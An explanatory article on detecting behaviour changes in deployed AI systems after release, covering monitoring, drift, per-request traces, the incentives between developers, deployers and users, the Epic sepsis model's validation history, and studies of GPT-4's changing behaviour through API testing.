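# Observing AI systems after release: how changes in behaviour are detected, and how incentives between developers, deployers and users hide them

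## What it means to observe an AI system in use, and who can see what

AI developers now commonly test their systems before release, under controlled conditions and on questions the testers picked. In real use, people ask things no tester thought of, companies swap out parts of the system, and facts the system learned in training go out of date. Observing an AI system after release means collecting enough evidence about its behaviour in use to notice when that behaviour changes and to work out why. Engineers have done this for ordinary software for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. But AI systems are far more likely than ordinary software to keep running normally while giving wrong answers.

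An AI product usually involves several parties. The *developer* is the organisation that trains or builds the model or system, the *deployer* puts it to use in its own product or work, and the *user* is the person who works or talks with it. For example, if an online shop has an assistant on its website to handle refund requests, the shop is the deployer, the company that trained the assistant's language model is the developer, and the customer requesting a refund is the user. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its standing instructions (the system prompt), controls how much of the earlier conversation it receives, connects it to tools such as the order database, and determines its default settings.

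### Monitoring and observability

Suppose the shop's assistant replies to every message within two seconds and never crashes, but wrongly tells one customer in ten that a faulty kettle does not qualify for a refund. The engineers' dashboard shows good response times, error rates and uptime. These figures are correct, but they measure the delivery of the answers, not their content. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality or fairness declines, which engineers call a silent failure.

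*Monitoring* is repeated measurement of a system in use against something chosen in advance, such as a two-second limit on replies. *Observability* is how well recorded data lets someone detect a change in behaviour, even one nobody predicted, and trace it to its cause. The shop could start monitoring wrongful refusals tomorrow, but only if it already suspected them. The assistant's observability depends on whether an employee who becomes suspicious in March can still find out what it told people with faulty goods in January, and on what grounds. A *blind spot* is behaviour that the existing measurements cannot show, or that nobody with access has reason to look for.

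Even detailed technical records can fail to show that an AI system has made a mistake. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. In the first example, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds nothing free. Every tool call returns a success code, because the cancellation did succeed. In the second, an expenses agent reads a receipt for a sightseeing tour, classifies it as a conference activity and reimburses it. The record of which steps ran, and in what order, looks normal.

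Anyone who says an assistant's answers have got worse needs a standard of comparison. A *baseline* is a measurement of earlier behaviour to compare later behaviour with, such as the share of refund requests the assistant refused in its first month. *Ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome used to judge an output, which in this example is whether the customer qualified for a refund under the shop's rules. If refusals rise from 20% to 30%, comparison with the baseline reveals the change, but the assistant could be faulty or more customers could be asking for refunds they don't qualify for. Ground truth is needed to tell which.

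The *detection delay* is the time between a problem starting and someone who can fix it recognising it. Averaging over all traffic tends to lengthen this delay. Imagine a fault that affects only customers on one version of the shop's app, who make up 5% of the traffic, and triples their refusal rate from 20% to 60%. The overall rate rises only from 20% to 22%, which nobody would notice on a chart that varies by a couple of points every week. A chart for that *slice*, meaning a part of the traffic that shares some property, would show the rise at once.

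### Drift and emergent behaviour

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between them and the truth. The inputs may change, as when the assistant starts getting questions after Christmas from people who received kettles as presents and have no order number. Engineers often call this *data drift*. In what they often call *concept drift*, the right answer changes while the question stays the same, as when the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60 and the assistant keeps applying the old limit. Drift can also start when the developer replaces the model or when someone changes the harness, perhaps by adding a single line to the system prompt.

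Replacing a model can do damage even when the new one is better by most measures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with teams that had gradually fitted their instructions, surrounding software and tests to one model's behaviour. A newer model could break the workflow, so some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

Drift is easier to notice than to attribute to a fault, since sales campaigns and holidays also change the metrics. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with people who do this work, one of whom complained that the metrics "naturally go up or down". Another team learned only after a few months that a filter in its data processing had been discarding a quarter of the data. A third team saw its predictions shift and split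 the results by subgroup. Every group had changed, some towards more false alarms and others towards more missed cases, which pointed to an internal fault rather than an event in one market. The cause was an outage in an upstream system.

*Emergent behaviour* is even harder to observe. It is a pattern in use that nobody designed or tested for and that shows only across many interactions. For example, customers might discover that the word "dangerous" gets a refund without further questions, and tell others. Each conversation, read alone, looks like a sensible response to a worried person. To find the pattern, someone would have to store thousands of conversations in a form that allows comparison, then compare them.

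### The trace of one request

The basic unit of evidence is the *trace*, the linked record of every step taken to serve one request or task, including the model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and versions. Suppose the shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. A customer's kettle arrived 50 days ago and broke. The shop sent a replacement, which arrived ten days ago and leaks. She asks for her money back, and the assistant politely refuses. A useful trace of that request would look like this.

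| Step | What happens | What the trace should hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer describes the leak and asks for a refund | A trace number, the time, her message, her app version, the server pool that handled it |
| 2 | The harness assembles the model's input | The version of the system prompt and the exact text sent, so that any omitted earlier message is apparent |
| 3 | The model requests the order record | The model's version and settings, its full output |
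| 4 | The order tool returns a record | The search terms, the record itself, any error code |
| 5 | The policy tool returns the refund rules | The version of the rules and the passage retrieved |
| 6 | The model writes a refusal | Its full input and output, the model version |
| 7 | The shop sends the reply | The text as sent, the total time taken |
| 8 | Nine days later an employee reverses the refusal | The reversal and its reason, under the same trace number |

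If the record holds only success codes, this request looks like good service. If it also holds the contents, an engineer can see that at step 4 the tool returned the original order, which was 50 days old, when the customer was writing about the replacement. The model applied the rule correctly, but to the wrong kettle. The fault is in the order lookup, and a better model would not have helped. Step 8 is the only step that contains ground truth, and it is also the most likely to be missing, because the reversal happens in another department's software more than a week later.

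Wang and colleagues describe a refund that fails more visibly. Their policy agent approves the refund but labels two fields "reason" and "amount", where the payment interface expects "refund_reason_code" and "refund_amount". The interface rejects the request about a third of a second later. The error message appears at the payment step, but the previous agent caused it, and the shared trace number connects the two. They argue that a trace for agents must include the inputs and outputs of each step, because a model generates that content anew on each run and it may differ. There is no settled common format for such records yet. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that much conventional monitoring uses, has drafted one for model calls, but the draft, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, has the status "development".

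A record also has to reach someone in time. Wang and colleagues tested this on 96 runs of small workflows such as order processing, and planted a mistake in 72 of them. When repair began only after a final check had failed, 99% of the runs ended in the correct state, but only half avoided an unsafe operation. For example, the agent had already modified the wrong order, and the permanent audit record showed it. When a detector checked each step and could interrupt the run, the share of safe runs rose to 87.5%. The detector caught all 72 planted mistakes and raised no false alarms. These were single, deliberate errors in a controlled benchmark, and real deployments are unlikely to be so simple. But wherever an agent can take actions that nobody can undo, there should still be a difference between reaching the correct end state and getting there safely.

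### Who can see what

No single party to the kettle refund holds the whole trace. A typical arrangement has four of them, counting the cloud host whose servers run the model or the shop's software. (Developers sometimes do their own hosting, and contracts vary a great deal in who may read what.)

| Party | Sees | Cannot see | Gains by looking | Loses by looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model versions, its own test results, traffic from many deployers where it runs the service and its contracts allow access | The shop's order records, what became of the customer, any use of a model that runs on other people's machines | Early warning of faults, material for the next model | Money and staff time; it may find faults it then has to disclose, or break privacy promises |
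| Cloud host | Load, delays, hardware faults, failed requests | Usually the content of the answers, and whether they were right | A stable service and accurate bills | Customers' trust, if it reads their data |
| Deployer | Conversations, tool calls, its own harness, complaints | Changes inside the model, the developer's servers, other deployers' experience | Fewer wrong decisions and less liability | Staff time and storage; it may find errors that were saving it money |
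| User | Her own conversation and what came of it | Other people's cases, versions, the reason for the refusal | A correction of her own case | Her time, while most of the benefit of a report goes to others |

The right-hand columns matter as much as the middle ones. An *incentive mismatch* exists when the party that can observe a problem does not bear the harm. A wrongful refusal costs the customer $40 and saves the shop $40. If the shop judges its assistant by the share of conversations that end without a human employee, a customer who gives up counts as a success. The developer earns the same fee for a wrong answer as for a right one. The customer has a strong reason to care, but she sees only one conversation and cannot tell whether the problem is part of a pattern.

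If the assistant instead paid refunds to people who don't qualify, the shop would lose the money, and its accountants would probably find the problem within a month or so, using the same records and tools. The two errors can take different amounts of time to detect even if everyone is honest, because people investigate their own losses. Reputation, competition from better shops and, in some places, legal duties to monitor also give shops reasons to look for errors that harm customers, but how far these close the gap is an empirical question.

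### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest recent collection of testimony is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. About 200 outside experts from universities and industry attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and excerpts from the papers were classified under the same themes.

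The resulting scheme has six kinds of monitoring. *Functionality* monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, and *operational* monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. *Human factors* monitoring checks whether the system is transparent to the people who deal with it and whether its output is of high quality. The other three cover *security* against attack and misuse, *compliance* with laws and rules, and *large-scale impacts* on human flourishing. The kettle shop's dashboard is operational monitoring, and the wrongful refusals fall under functionality.

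Under the operational heading, participants described logs scattered across distributed infrastructure. In the shop's case, the eight steps of one refund could easily be spread across three companies' systems, and someone would have to reassemble them into a trace. Under functionality, participants reported a lack of good ground truth. One paper in the review describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

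Other obstacles affect all six kinds. According to the reviewed literature, developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and pass the information on. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers can also block sharing. When discussing competition, participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in high-consequence fields, and said that a vendor has little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. They also saw few reasons for anyone to report incidents. Much of the relevant information is proprietary, disclosure can bring legal exposure, and some participants did not know where to report a model's behaviour.

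This deserves some weight because it is close to a description of the incentive mismatch by people who work inside it. But Rao and colleagues present it as a record of experts' views and do not measure how common any of these problems is. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings, the two smaller workshops were by invitation, and people who attend an event on monitoring probably find monitoring more important, and more difficult, than their colleagues do. The text gives a total of over 250 participants, but the three attendance figures it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

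### What teams do in practice

Surveys and interviews come a little closer to measuring frequencies, though none of them uses a random sample. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work on machine-learning systems. Of these, 77% monitor their systems in use. Automated monitoring is the main method for 47% of all respondents, manual monitoring for 19% and user feedback for 9%, while a few combine methods. Another 11% neither monitor nor report ever having had a problem in operation, which is weak evidence that they had none. Roughly 40% said that it takes them three days or more to identify and fix a problem. That figure combines detection and repair, and it covers only problems that somebody eventually found. The sample also leans heavily towards small teams, and 35% of respondents live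 in Pakistan.

Missing ground truth seems to be less of a problem in the survey than in the NIST workshops. Problems with data quality and availability, including missing ground truth, made up only 8% of the challenges that respondents named, far behind extra workload and complicated set-up. These teams may have better access to correct answers, but it seems at least as likely that they are still getting their alerts to work and have not yet reached the stage where missing ground truth causes problems.

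Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with a total of 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online retailers, and their findings give some support to the second reading. Teams in six of the groups tracked the statistics of their models' predictions, while teams in four tracked what happened afterwards, such as sales or losses prevented. Outcomes are hard to track partly because a system's own actions can hide them. If a model flags a payment as fraudulent and the bank blocks it, the bank never learns whether the payment was honest. One financial technology firm gets round this by not acting on the model's predictions for a small share of its traffic. Other teams said that regulation or business risk ruled this out.

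Most of the teams in these sessions relied on people happening to notice when outputs were incorrect. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant. This works well enough when colleagues see the outputs and know the field, but it misses errors that only customers see.

Teams also traced causes largely by hand. They kept records of software versions and settings, but one participant said that nothing automatically linked a changed setting to the alert that followed. One team needed "a pretty busy two weeks" to trace a rise in false alarms to a configuration change in the intake of source data. The gaps were worst where one team's system handed over to another's, because the people who saw the symptom were not responsible for the part that had failed. Visibility is therefore divided between teams within a company, as it is between companies.

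Agents have made human judgement more central, at least for now. Pan and colleagues studied 20 deployments through interviews and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Among the 31 who answered the question on evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used a second model as a judge, often alongside human review. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, so they had no ready-made baseline to rerun when a model changed. In one insurance case, the only feedback on real outcomes came late, as financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. These percentages are not meant as estimates for the whole industry, and the sample skews towards the researchers' professional networks.

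There is little documented evidence on whether the available monitoring methods work. The literature review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these 78, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate the method in live production. For generative AI, which includes the shop's assistant, most of the evidence comes from outside the academic literature, and much of it consists of vendors' claims.

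## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection, and it can make a patient's organs fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, but sepsis is hard to tell apart from other illnesses in its first hours. More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which also offers them a predictive model that is supposed to recognise sepsis sooner.

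The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a fairly simple statistical formula that turns data from a patient's record into a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has set. Epic is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctors and nurses are the users. Patients bear most of the harm if the model fails, but they usually don't see the score, the threshold or the alerts.

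### What the University of Michigan measured

Hospitals had been using the model for several years before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a large independent test. The researchers examined the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used clinical data and diagnosis codes to identify which patients had developed sepsis, then compared the results with the model's scores, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

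| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Even these figures overstate its usefulness, because most of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged had received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert could most plausibly have helped the 183 who had not.

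The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of a model's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

The one-in-eight figure assumes that staff examine each patient only once, but the score keeps updating, so the same patient can trigger alerts repeatedly. If staff re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would carry out 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. People who receive that many false alarms tend to stop reacting to alerts,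 including the correct ones, which is called *alert fatigue*.

### How one model can score 0.87 and 0.47

Epic's figures and Michigan's can both be correct because they measure different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, made this point in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis doctors will recognise, and when.

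Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on data from 77,582 stays at the same hospital, changing only the point after which they ignored its scores.

| Scores counted until | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
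| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Staff first ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so the score can rise when a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them. Kamran and colleagues call this *label leakage*, meaning that the inputs already contain a trace of the answer. An alert that arrives after the prescription looks correct in the statistics but gives the doctor no new information.

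Some of the drop occurs because less data is available early in a stay. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that Epic's model did rely on clinicians' suspicions. This study covered only one hospital, and results for the first version elsewhere have been better in some cases and equally bad in others. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency departments.

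Epic rejected the Michigan findings, telling reporters that the threshold of 6 was low and would produce many false positives. Low thresholds do have that effect, but Kamran and colleagues note that Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Epic's better argument was that sepsis deaths had fallen at hospitals using its system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, Epic cited a 22% fall at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, and a 7% fall at Yale. Healthcare Innovation gives the Prisma figure as 4%. The two Prisma figures would agree if 22% is the relative fall and 4% is in percentage points (a fall from 18% to 14%, for example), but neither outlet explains the difference. An inaccurate alarm might still reduce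 deaths if it makes staff think about sepsis more often. But deaths can also fall because a hospital trains its staff or changes its procedures when it installs the alarm, so these figures alone cannot establish that the model's predictions were responsible.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Its nurses had complained of too many alerts.

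*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later checked the nurses' account against alert data from four health systems, comparing the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

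Part of the rise in the share came from the drop in patient numbers. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were absent. If none of them would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have made the share 14%. The drop in patient numbers can therefore account for at most five of the roughly eleven percentage points. The rest must come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model flagged as septic for some other reason.

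Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, favour the second explanation. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off. They call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, an example of the concept drift described in the previous section. This is plausible, since a COVID-19 patient can have a high fever without a bacterial infection. But it is not settled whether the alerts became less accurate that spring. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model distinguished septic patients from others about equally well among patients with and without COVID-19.

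The committee did not need to settle the question, because nurses on overloaded wards can't use 43% more alerts even if all of the alerts are correct. The hospital's procedures for responding to them were also written for bacterial sepsis.

### The population stability index

A hospital could have watched for this change automatically. One standard tool is the *population stability index* (PSI), which measures how far a distribution has moved from its baseline. An analyst divides the values into bins, calculates what share of cases falls into each bin before and after, and adds up one term per bin:

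PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

When a bin grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative. Either way their product is positive, so growth in one bin cannot cancel shrinkage in another. With only two bins, alert and no alert, the pandemic figures give:

| Bin | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
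| Alert | 0.09 | 0.21 | +0.12 | +0.847 | 0.102 |
| No alert | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.12 | −0.141 | 0.017 |
| Sum | | | | | **0.119** |

A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and anything higher as a large one. By that rule, an alert rate that more than doubled barely counts as a moderate shift. For the second week after the first COVID-19 cases, when 15% of patients had alerts, the same calculation gives 0.03. A monitor with a limit of 0.1 would not have raised an alarm until the following week, which is about when Michigan acted on its nurses' complaints. Finer bins would have made the monitor more sensitive, because splitting a bin never lowers the index and can raise it. A plain chart of daily alerts would probably have worked just as well.

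The index also does not measure whether alerts are right, whatever bins are used. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 90 alerts, of which ten are right. A month later it has 210 alerts. If the patients are sicker and 35 of those alerts are right, the alarm's precision has risen from one in nine to one in six. If the extra alerts all come from viral fevers and still only ten are right, its precision has fallen to one in 21. The index is 0.12 in both cases. If the hospital still has 90 alerts but only five are right, the index is zero, although precision has halved.

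The outcomes never enter the formula, so the index can show a hospital when to look but not whether accuracy fell.

### Outcomes that arrive late, and outcomes the alarm has changed

It takes time to confirm which patients had sepsis. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients with sepsis typically stayed in hospital for about 11 days, and billing codes come after discharge. There are also few cases, about 56 a week in a large hospital, based on the first Michigan study. If the model normally catches a third of them, chance alone can move that share by about 12 percentage points in either direction from week to week, so a real decline from 33% to 25% could easily go unnoticed for a month or more.

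One remedy is to score each prediction as soon as its outcome is known. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes this method, called *prequential testing*, which economic forecasters already use. Scoring still has to wait for the outcome, but not for someone to start a study.

A harder problem is that a working alarm changes the outcomes used to judge it. If the model flags a patient at eight in the morning, a doctor gives antibiotics at nine, and the infection clears before any organ is affected, the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis and the alert counts as a false alarm. The model therefore appears to perform worse when staff respond well. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such responses *confounding medical interventions*.

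Errors can also make the alarm look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from a doctor's orders for a culture and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. If it does, a patient whose kidneys are failing for an unrelated reason meets the definition, and the alert counts as correct.

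The 2021 validation avoided most of this because Wong and colleagues excluded stays in which the alerts could have reached staff. That is possible only while a system is running silently somewhere. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals begin this way, with scores hidden from everyone on the ward, which has few drawbacks before launch. Once staff depend on the alerts, a hospital can make a clean comparison again only by withholding alerts for some patients, which few doctors would accept if they believe the alarm works.

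### Who had reason to check

Epic was the only party that could have compared results across all its customers, if its contracts allowed it. It had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic had a reason to look for failures, to protect its reputation. But a poor result would have hurt its efforts to get more hospitals to use the model, and customers had little independent evidence to check Epic's figures against.

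Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cites an investigation by the health news site STAT. This does not prove that any hospital skipped a check because of the money. But paying a hospital to switch on a model gives it no reason to find out whether the model works, and some reason not to switch it off.

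The hospitals had the best evidence. Their own records held the scores, prescriptions and diagnoses, so each of them could have drawn up a table like the one in the Michigan study. They also had a reason to want an effective alarm, since federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis. But most of them probably lacked analysts with time to spare. Michigan is a research university, and its staff could publish the results. Even there, the study came out in June 2021, two and a half years after the first scores it covered.

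Nurses and doctors noticed the excess alerts within weeks because each false alarm took up their time. They were much less likely to notice the missed cases. When the model fails to flag a septic patient, nothing appears on the screen, and the doctor who diagnoses the sepsis an hour later has no particular reason to wonder why there was no alert. This probably explains much of the difference between the two detection delays.

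Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to act on such complaints. They propose committees that watch for changes in patients, equipment and medical practice, and that tell clinicians what happened to each report. These committees would have helped with the flood of alerts, but less with the missed cases, which a hospital finds only by reviewing the records of patients who had no alert.

### The second version

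Epic released a revised model in 2022. It replaces the old formula with a large set of decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the revised model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan, with the old version running in the background for comparison.

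| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Alerts that were right, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, and the results broadly match Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It also performed fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown that they suspected sepsis (0.80 to 0.90), where the first version had failed. But between 74% and 87% of alerts, depending on the site, were still false. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for some hours, and when the researchers simulated this, it cut the number of alerts considerably but did not make the remaining ones much more reliable.

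The differences between sites matter as much as the average. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. The test at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the scores in that situation.

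These figures may somewhat overstate performance, because the new model was already sending alerts during the test and could have influenced the orders that define sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the switch and found no significant change. This suggests that the switch itself did not affect the rates, but it is weaker evidence about alerts in general, because the old model had already been sending them at all four sites. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

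The same dependence may help explain why the first version stayed in use for so long. Michigan turned its alerts back on at some point after the 2020 pause and used them until it adopted the new model in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

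### What the regulator requires

No authority would have found these problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* explains that the sepsis model did not need a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before hospitals used it. No formal system tracked the model's safety or performance across sites, and nobody had to report centrally when a faulty prediction led to poor care.

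FDA review does not guarantee monitoring either. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models the agency had approved had a plan for surveillance after release. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real-world use, but the request did not require anyone to measure it. In August 2026, *From Algorithm to Bedside* still described surveillance after release as rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory, and most clinical AI tools as never systematically re-evaluated.

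A workable monitoring plan can be simple. *SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, includes an example in which a hospital reviews its model every quarter and must validate it again if the frequency of the disease shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. The two triggers detect a changed population and lost accuracy separately, which an index of alerts alone cannot do. Epic's first version had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, so it would have failed the accuracy test there in its first review.

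## Testing a model service from outside

The University of Michigan could check its sepsis alarm because the hospital held the scores, the prescriptions and the diagnoses. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model has much less information. It sends a prompt to an *application programming interface* (API), a connection through which one program uses another, and gets text back. It can't inspect the model, the servers or any instructions and filters that the host (often the developer itself) has added. Outside researchers have the same limited access. Both can still detect changes by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers, but they need to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

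### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to two versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had frozen one version of each model in March 2023 and another in June, and offered them all through its API. The models are now obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but the dispute about what the scores meant is still relevant.

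| Task | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Correct | 84% to 51% | 50% to 76% |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range | 500 | Correct | 84% to 35% | 31% to 48% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Answered | 98% to 22% | Up 2 points |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code runs as delivered | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |

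(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

On the three other tasks, GPT-4 improved slightly on visual puzzles, fell from 87% to 82% on US medical exam questions, and rose from 1% to 38% on questions that required several Wikipedia searches. The March score of 1% was partly due to the harness, which required replies in a fixed format. In one example, GPT-4 had found the correct answer, but the harness could not parse it and returned an error.

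The medical exam shows how an average can hide changes. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12% of its answers were different in June, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change was chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey opinions changed. When they ran the same version twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real difference between versions. This kind of control is still unusual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls the 2.8% and 7.0% figures the closest published counterpart to its own check for noise, and notes that none of the drift studies it reviews states how small a change it could have detected.

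### Lost ability or changed habit?

Many readers took the first release of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. A model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Developers build capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which they don't repeat, and then regularly adjust behaviour through cheaper *fine-tuning*. Behaviour should therefore change much more often than capability.

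Narayanan and Kapoor found two faults in the study. Its first release tested only 500 numbers, all prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all the numbers prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Both versions were guessing, and the apparent collapse in accuracy was a switch from one guess to the other. On the programming problems, nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running as delivered.

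The revised study, the source of the table above, addresses both points. With the formatting removed, GPT-4's success rate on the programming problems rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so its code had improved, which supports the critics' point.

Chen and colleagues' response on prime numbers is weaker. They added 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. But they drew them at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Anyone who called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score 84% without doing any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with factors below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out reasoning steps, and its logic was mostly sound in eight cases that the researchers read, so it may have done better than this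 rule on some numbers. But the 84% is not good evidence that it could test for primes.

The revised study puts more weight on a decline in following instructions, which fits the critics' account fairly well. On one such test, GPT-4's score fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised an answer that should have been in lower case. A person would hardly notice, but a program that looks for the exact word would fail every time. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes harm deployers. They later summarised the finding as showing that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). James Zou, one of the study's three researchers, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

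### A two-sample test on text

Accuracy scores only work for questions with a known answer. Many deployers first want to know only whether the service still behaves as it did last month. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapted one to language models.

The tester chooses a fixed list of prompts, collects several answers to each as a baseline, and later collects a second set with the same settings. The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets. Gao and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which starts from a rule for scoring how similar two answers to the same prompt are:

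MMD = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets
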